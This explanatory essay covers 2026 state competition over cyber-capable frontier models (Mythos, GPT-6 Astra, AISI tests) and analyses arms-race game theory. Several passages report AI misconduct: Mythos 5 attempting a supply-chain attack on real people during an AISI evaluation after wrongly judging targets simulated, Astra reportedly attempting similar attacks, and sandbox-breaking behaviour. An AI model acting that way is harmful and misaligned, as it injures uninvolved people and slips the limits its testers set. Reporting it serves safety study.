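# State competition over frontier AI models and the fear of being left behind

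## The models, the events of 2026 and the actors

Governments compete over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, by trying to obtain them, build their own, or keep rivals from obtaining them. In 2026 this competition came to centre on cyber capability, a model's ability to find software flaws, write programs that exploit them, and carry out or stop attacks.

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its cyber capability. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, under a programme named Project Glasswing. Within hours of the announcement, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, gathered financial executives to warn them about the model. Officials in Canada, Britain, India, Japan and Australia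 held or scheduled similar meetings in the following weeks. Who could use this commercial product had quickly become a concern for governments as well as for Anthropic.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its designers did not intend. In a buffer overflow, which is a common kind, the program reserves memory for some input, fails to check how long the input is, and writes the excess over the memory next to it. An exploit is an input or a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A crude exploit for a buffer overflow crashes the program, while a skilful one arranges the excess data so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution.

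A patch is corrected code, and it protects only users who install it. Researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maintainers do not yet know about it and so have no patch for it. People who find flaws usually tell the maintainers privately and publish later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the convention as waiting 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes first, so that users have time to update.

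Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in unfamiliar code. Writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and spares maintainers a false alarm. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page that introduced the programme, attributes the model's cyber strength to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. If that is right, a developer cannot easily remove the dangerous skill without making the model worse at programming. After finding a flaw, an attacker needs only one route into one target, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write the patch, distribute it and get people to install it.

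How a model reaches its users matters as much as what it can do. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Some developers publish their weights, and models released this way are called open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models and sell hosted access instead. Customers send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and receive the output. The developer can refuse hosted access, monitor it or switch it off, as Anthropic did for every user of two models in June after a US export directive.

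### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began with eleven partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. All of them used the model through services hosted by Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to press reports, a few members of a private Discord channel gained unauthorised access to the model on the day of the announcement.

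Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June, when *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join, each once it had met Anthropic's security requirements. Some accounts date the expansion to May, but on 22 May the company still counted approximately 50 partners. Accounts also differ on the programme's size, with some giving 150 organisations and others 200. The number added was about 150, which brought the total to approximately 200, as 9to5Mac (2026) also estimated at the time. The new group brought in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first had covered thinly.

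Anthropic presented the programme as a head start. It expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models (models at or above the level of Mythos Preview) within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. It also conceded that nobody, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model, and from customers who received it on favourable terms.

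Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of the highly rated ones. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094 (62.4%). In this sample, the model seldom flagged a flaw that didn't exist, but it often overstated the severity of real ones. Maintainers had so far patched only a small fraction of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them.

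### Independent tests

The fullest outside measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

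The second kind is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model must work through from end to end. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems, although it got stuck in the office-network part rather than on those systems.

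In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI estimates how long a task, measured in human expert time, the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend by a wide margin. By then Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks in AISI's suite on every attempt, so the suite could no longer measure the model's limit.

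The spring ranges had no active defenders, lacked much of the usual defensive software, and carried no penalty for setting off alarms. Each run began with the model already inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. With only ten attempts per model, the gap between three completions and six is weak evidence on its own.

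### The dispute over how large a step it was

Sceptics doubted that Mythos Preview was much of an advance. One target was a test that Anthropic had built around Firefox. An independent security researcher who examined Anthropic's technical report pointed out that the model had not attacked the browser that people actually use. It had attacked a stand-in with reduced security features, and Claude Opus 4.6 had found the bugs beforehand. Mythos Preview reached full code execution in 72.4% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that almost every success relied on the same two bugs, both since patched. Without those two the rate fell below 5%. The test is good evidence that the model can turn a promising opening into a working exploit again and again. It is poor evidence of breadth, and it has no bearing on discovery. (Mozilla's 271 fixes are a separate matter, since they concern Firefox itself.)

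Small open models raised another doubt. In one outside test, all eight open models tested identified one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the chunks of text that developers bill by. Mythos Preview cost its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes discovering a vulnerability from developing an exploit for it. The public debate had treated these two skills as one.

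Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks on exploits into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. Epoch AI also found that some testers had seen no lead because they had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing partners received. The result does not depend on the Firefox test. Large gains also appeared on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and leaves the standard protections on, though Anthropic supported that benchmark's development.

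The evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to discover vulnerabilities is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. The increase could be due to a better model or to the sudden availability of $100 million in credits for searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview then found one further flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unaided in a whole codebase, but the claim is consistent with the view that earlier models were already good at discovery. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview's advantage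 in discovery probably lay in producing fewer false positives and ranking its findings better.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models simply untrue. He also objected that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic answers that releasing them would endanger users until patches are in place. Schneier's doubt about Mythos's advantage in finding vulnerabilities is reasonable, and the public evidence does not refute it. But that doubt does not affect the finding on exploits, which attackers need to turn a list of bugs into an attack.

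### Capability in December 2026

Mythos Preview is no longer at the frontier. On 9 June Anthropic released a single successor model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards that divert risky requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was available only to approved users. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced an intermediate form of access, in which security products run the model and give users a patch or an alert without letting them steer the model directly.

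OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. In OpenAI's test of prompts designed to get round the model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

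CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack tasks from the security firm Irregular, allows a rough comparison between companies. According to figures Epoch AI collected in June, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for its Astra. In a separate Irregular suite on real software and hardware, neither of these OpenAI models solved any challenges in the "Elite" tier.

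The strongest public result is from 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a network connection but no login details, and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of a protected research domain's administrator. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI.

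The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, one important Windows defence was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, it also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. It expects open-weight models to reach comparable strength during 2027.

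Both companies released new restricted models in November. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). OpenAI claims the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown (NDTV, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*).

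Anthropic followed with Mythos 5.2. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it invites organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access. In the company's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Some of these vulnerabilities may have been in the training data, since they were already public. According to an Anthropic footnote in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), the two models are roughly level on the company's other evaluations. AISI expects to test other developers' models on its hardest ranges, but its December results cover only OpenAI's, so they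 do not show whether Astra or Mythos 5.2 is stronger.

Testing such models carries its own risks. In July, during an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In reruns, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

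### The actors

- Anthropic develops the Claude models, including Mythos and Fable, and decides who takes part in Project Glasswing.
- OpenAI develops the GPT models and gives vetted security teams access to its cyber models through a programme named Daybreak.
- Google develops the competing Gemini models, and is also a Glasswing partner that sells hosted access to Claude through its cloud.
- The US Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive civilian technology, mainly through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).
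- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, reportedly used Mythos even though its parent, the Defense Department, had blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests frontier models, in some cases before release.
- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models.
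- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises member states and supports their cooperation on cyber threats.

### Timeline, April to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 7 April | Bessent and Powell warn US financial executives about the model |
| April | AISI reports that Mythos Preview finished its 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts |
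| 16 April | The White House and Anthropic meet about Mythos |
| 19 April | Press reports say that the NSA is using Mythos |
| 12 May | Press reports say that Anthropic refused a Chinese think-tank member's request for access |
| May | AISI reports 6 of 10 for a newer Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities found |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 further organisations |
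| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government bars non-US nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all customers |
| 26 June | Anthropic starts to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces that the Commerce Department has lifted the restrictions |
| July | Mythos 5 attempts an attack on real people during an AISI evaluation |
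| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to roll out GPT-6 Astra |
| 8 October | Anthropic launches OSS Scanner, a free vulnerability scanner for open-source projects |
| 23 October | AISI publishes its investigation of the July incident |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
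| 1 December | AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved its hardest range |

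## What an arms race is, and whether competition over AI is one

An arms race is an unusually fast build-up of military power in which each rival arms because the other does. Politicians, executives and journalists apply the phrase to almost any competition over AI, from chip factories to chatbots. The label matters because a government that believes it is in an arms race will accept costs and dangers that it would refuse in a contest for market share.

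### Definitions and a test

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace strictly defined an arms race as two or more states increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. He applied the term only to states with roughly comparable capabilities whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on one another. He considered 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, normal growth for a military budget, and said that growth in an arms race is above 10% and sometimes as high as 20 or 25%. At 4.5% a budget doubles in about 16 years, and at 25% in about three.

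Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adopts this definition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He notes that other scholars set different thresholds or none, but that growth well above normal is a common criterion. His historical examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

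A state that replaces old equipment with new technology at a normal pace is only modernising its forces, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. Commercial rivalry can be very fast, but companies pursue revenue, and they compete under governments that can impose rules on all of them, whereas no authority can do this for states. For example, when automated trading caused sudden stock market crashes, regulators required exchanges to halt trading if prices moved too quickly.

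That absence of authority creates the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). An arms race is one possible result, though states may also respond with alliances or negotiations, or not at all. Making a rival less secure may deter an attack, but it is harmful when the rival responds and both end up no safer than before, or worse off. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany's interest in chemical weapons came partly from fear of French work on them, and their use increased the suffering on both sides without giving either much advantage.

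These forms of competition differ in whether each side is responding to the other, whether the build-up is abnormally fast, and whether its purpose is military.

| Form of competition | Reciprocal? | Abnormally fast? | Military purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Yes, between states | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary modernisation | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Commercial rivalry | Yes, between companies | Sometimes | No |

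The table has no row for the security dilemma because it describes the situation states are in, however they respond to it. According to Jervis, the dilemma is weaker and cooperation is easier when defence has the advantage over attack, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

Other states cannot easily tell whether a Mythos-class model is meant for attack or defence, because both use the same skills. A foreign government that sees the United States restrict such a model cannot tell whether it is protecting its own networks or preparing to break into someone else's. It is less clear whether the models favour attack or defence. Attackers have the easier task, but defenders who receive a model first, as under Project Glasswing, can fix some vulnerabilities before anyone else looks for them.

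### Chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and China supports domestic substitutes, so the competition over chips is reciprocal. It also involves huge sums. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Stargate, a $500 billion American infrastructure project backed by technology companies and endorsed by President Trump, which its supporters justify by the need to stay competitive.

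The military purpose is much harder to establish. The same chips can run a shopping assistant or a weapons simulation, and most of the money comes from companies that expect to sell computing power. Washington has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A government would be unlikely to do that if it regarded these chips as armaments for its rival.

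Competition over chips is therefore better described as an industrial contest in which one side also tries to cut off the other's supplies. It can still make war more likely, because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between China and the United States.

### Military AI

Military AI has a military purpose, and the major powers watch each other's programmes, but Scharre argues that it does not meet the speed criterion for an arms race. He cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1% and described the US-China contest as an "adoption competition", in which the side whose organisations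 use the technology better will win.

These figures support Scharre less than they seem to. Wallace's threshold is a growth rate for military spending, while 0.7% is AI's share of that spending at one moment. A small item can grow very fast without changing the total much. For AI alone to lift the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5% to 10%, AI spending would have to rise from $5 billion to $40 billion in a single year. Hardly any new technology could meet that standard in its early years, however intense the rivalry over it. The 2020 estimate is also old.

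*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) takes the opposite view, that arms race dynamics are already observable. It points to an exchange of military knowledge between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to the spread of AI capabilities tested on battlefields. This argument concerns imitation and diffusion rather than budgets, so it does not show that spending has passed Wallace's threshold. Scharre's preferred term, "security dilemma", fits both accounts.

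Scharre's other objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He does not conclude that falling behind is harmless. States can lose a great deal of power in a competition that is not an arms race. Between 1830 and 1890, for example, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7% in Russia, which was slow to industrialise.

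### Mythos-class models

Mythos-class models are the hardest case for Scharre's position because a program that writes working exploits is much closer to a weapon than electricity is. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview within two weeks of its announcement, and in June the US government barred foreign nationals from its successor. Progress has also been abnormally fast, as the British tests described earlier show.

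Scharre himself mentions a looser, biological sense of the term that suits these models well. As prey evolve better camouflage, predators evolve better detection, and neither gains a lasting advantage. Attackers and defenders who use the same kind of model to search the same software are in a similar position. If the United States reserves the best models for its own agencies and approved companies, other states have to assume that someone is searching their software with a better tool than they have, and the obvious response is to build their own. This is the best argument that competition over Mythos-class models has become an arms race.

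The case for calling AI competition an arms race is weakest on reciprocity between states. From April to December 2026, the leading models came from American companies competing with one another. Wallace's definition excludes growth that comes from domestic causes, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to make its models better at programming, which it says is the source of their cyber skill. The British tests also measure what models can do, and those capabilities may rise quickly without any state arming against another.

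An arms race requires a second state that builds faster because of the first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. China does not obviously talk or act as if it is, at least in public, and neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. This is only indirect evidence about competition over cyber models, which are a much nearer and cheaper goal than superintelligence.

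Even the word "race" fits poorly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a race has a defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled humans at most mental work. AGI might serve as a finish line, but cyber capability has no finish line because a stronger model can always follow.

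On this evidence, Mythos-class models are the product of a commercial race, and governments have begun to treat them as a strategic good. The security dilemma is already present, but an arms race would follow only if another state accelerated its own programme in response.

### A game between two states

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, shows how a security dilemma can lead to a race that neither side wants. Suppose two states each choose whether to race or restrain themselves, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below rank the outcomes for one state, with higher numbers better. The other state ranks its own outcomes the same way.

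| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Race while the rival restrains itself | 4 | 3 |
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Restrain oneself while the rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

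The assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of its top two outcomes. Each state prefers mutual restraint to a lead of its own, perhaps because the technology is dangerous or the race is expensive. Jervis's *Cooperation under the security dilemma* uses Rousseau's stag hunt to illustrate this kind of problem. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but each has to trust the others not to run after a hare. Policies that reward everyone if all cooperate "may bring disaster if they do not".

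The right choice now depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. The expected values are:

Restrain: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

Race: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better when 1 + 3*p* > 2 + *p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/2. A state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

Now suppose that the state comes to believe that being left behind would be a catastrophe. The value of restraining itself alone falls from 1 to −3, and nothing else changes:

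Restrain: 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 3

Race: 2 + *p*

Restraint is better only when 7*p* − 3 > 2 + *p*, which simplifies to *p* > 5/6. The state now needs to be more than 83% sure that its rival will also show restraint.

Before the change, a state that put the probability of its rival's restraint at 70% would hold back, because restraint was worth 3.1 and racing 2.7. After the change, restraint is worth 1.9 and racing is still worth 2.7, so the state races, even though the rival has done nothing new and the technology is the same. If the rival has the same fear and reasons the same way, both race and receive 2, when each could have received 4 if both had held back.

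The general rule is easiest to express in odds. Restraint pays when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (loss from restraint if the rival races) / (gain from restraint if the rival restrains itself too).

With the original numbers, the loss and the gain are both 1, so the odds that the rival will choose restraint have to be better than even. The fear of being left behind raises the loss to 5 (from 2 down to −3), so the odds have to be better than five to one. However large the loss, a state that was completely certain of its rival's restraint would still choose restraint itself. But as the loss grows, the certainty it needs soon exceeds what intelligence agencies or inspectors could provide.

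The figure of −3 is only an illustration, and much of the argument over AI policy is about what the real figure should be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that losing a race to AGI would be much less frightening if the winner did not gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, because the losers could then catch up. In the table, a temporary disadvantage would be near 1 and a permanent one far below zero. Beliefs about *p* matter as much. A government that calls the competition an arms race leads its rival to expect racing and so to lower its estimate of *p*. In an article that CNAS (2019) summarised, Scharre argued that the real danger for each country was this perception of a race, which could lead everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems.

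### Racing to the Precipice

In the two-state game, each state either races or doesn't, but competitors can usually choose how much caution to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice as a contest among *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

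Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is small, all teams are about equally capable, and any of them can overtake the rest by dropping precautions.

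Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's victory. But in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster is now higher by *ε*. The team has no reason to change its safety further once the gain equals the cost:

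*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1 / *n*, which gives *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), so it rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins. It needs only enough speed to make it pointless for the runner-up to cut precautions any further, and its safety equals its lead in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At *e* = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also work out an intermediate case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

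| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team in that position expects only a modest average gain from cutting precautions and may decide that it isn't worth the risk. A leader that knows its nearest rival is close behind will lose unless it cuts precautions, so knowledge adds the most pressure in close contests, and precautions fall furthest there. Extra teams increase the risk, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions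 and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

This result is consistent with the assurance game, in which better information can prevent a race, because the two concern different kinds of information. Evidence that a rival is holding back raises *p* and makes restraint easier, while evidence that a rival is close behind makes restraint harder. Published scores that compare companies' cyber models, such as those in the previous section, mostly provide evidence that a rival is close behind.

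The central assumption, that haste reduces safety, has support outside AI. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later contributed to a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so the example shows that haste is dangerous but not that competition between states causes haste.

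Other assumptions fit the events of 2026 less well. In the model, the first team to finish wins everything, but several Mythos-class models appeared within months of one another, and none ended the contest.

### Rivalry and shared danger in two papers from 2026

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. They define the security of country *i*, whose rival is country *j*, as

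*U*<sub>i</sub> = *m*<sub>i</sub> − *ψ* × *m*<sub>j</sub>

where *m* is the capability of a country's AI and *ψ* (psi), the rivalry coefficient, measures how much the rival's capability hurts. They assume that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. Each country then cuts alignment to the lowest workable level, well below what would be best for the world. Catalini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to competing AI laboratories.

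The equation does not quite support the emphasis on rivalry. Each unit of capability a country adds raises its security by exactly 1, whatever the value of *ψ*. A country with no rival (*ψ* = 0) would cut alignment just as far, because the formula leaves out the harm an accident would do. The coefficient does change how wasteful the race is. If two equal countries both add one unit of capability, each gains 1 − *ψ*, which is nothing when *ψ* = 1. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, enmity affects decisions, because each team weighs its wish to beat the others against the risk of disaster.

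This formula omits the dangers of racing. Rendall and colleagues see three in a race to AGI or superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and humans might lose control of the AI.

They expect a race to make war more likely in several ways. It would encourage states to automate military decisions, possibly including nuclear ones. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile stockpile, so each side could misjudge the balance of power, and a state might think itself ready for a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already weakened it. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that a state that cannot keep up may instead try to disrupt its rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war over AI is unlikely for now, because most leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries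 have nuclear weapons. They are less confident about what would happen if one side visibly began to pull ahead.

Loss of control would harm everyone, including a state that had stayed out of the race, and this changes the payoffs in the game above. Suppose that the shared danger lowers each state's payoff by 2 points whenever at least one of them races. Racing alone then falls from 3 to 1, racing together from 2 to 0, and restraint alone from −3 to −5, while mutual restraint stays at 4. Restraint is better when 4*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > *p*, which means *p* > 5/8. Fear of being left behind had raised the required confidence from 50% to 83%, and fear of a common disaster lowers it to about 63%, so a government that considers only one of these fears will misjudge how much trust it needs.

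People disagree about how much weight the common danger deserves. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues are discussing systems more powerful than any Mythos-class model, although an existing model did attack people outside its test during the British evaluation in July.

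### What the models leave out

All of these models simplify the choice. A state, like a company, can hold back in one respect and hurry in another. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April and released a successor two months later, and a foreign observer could reasonably have called that either restraint or racing. States also choose repeatedly and can respond to what they see, which gives them a reason to cooperate that they wouldn't have in a single round. A follower may also copy a leader. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If so, a state gains less by winning and loses less by holding back than the race argument implies.

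The most important fact the arms race comparison omits is that companies, not states, build the models. A government can decide to race only if it directs its companies or they already share its aims. American companies want foreign customers, light regulation and government contracts, and these aims can conflict with national policy. The June ban led Anthropic to cut off its American customers too, which temporarily deprived the country of the capability the ban was meant to guard.

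Companies may also gain from the belief in a race when their country does not. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the story of a geopolitical race lets private companies shape policy to entrench their own control. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. They accept that some of these people believe what they say. The companies' claims could still be true, but their interest in those claims is a good reason to check them.

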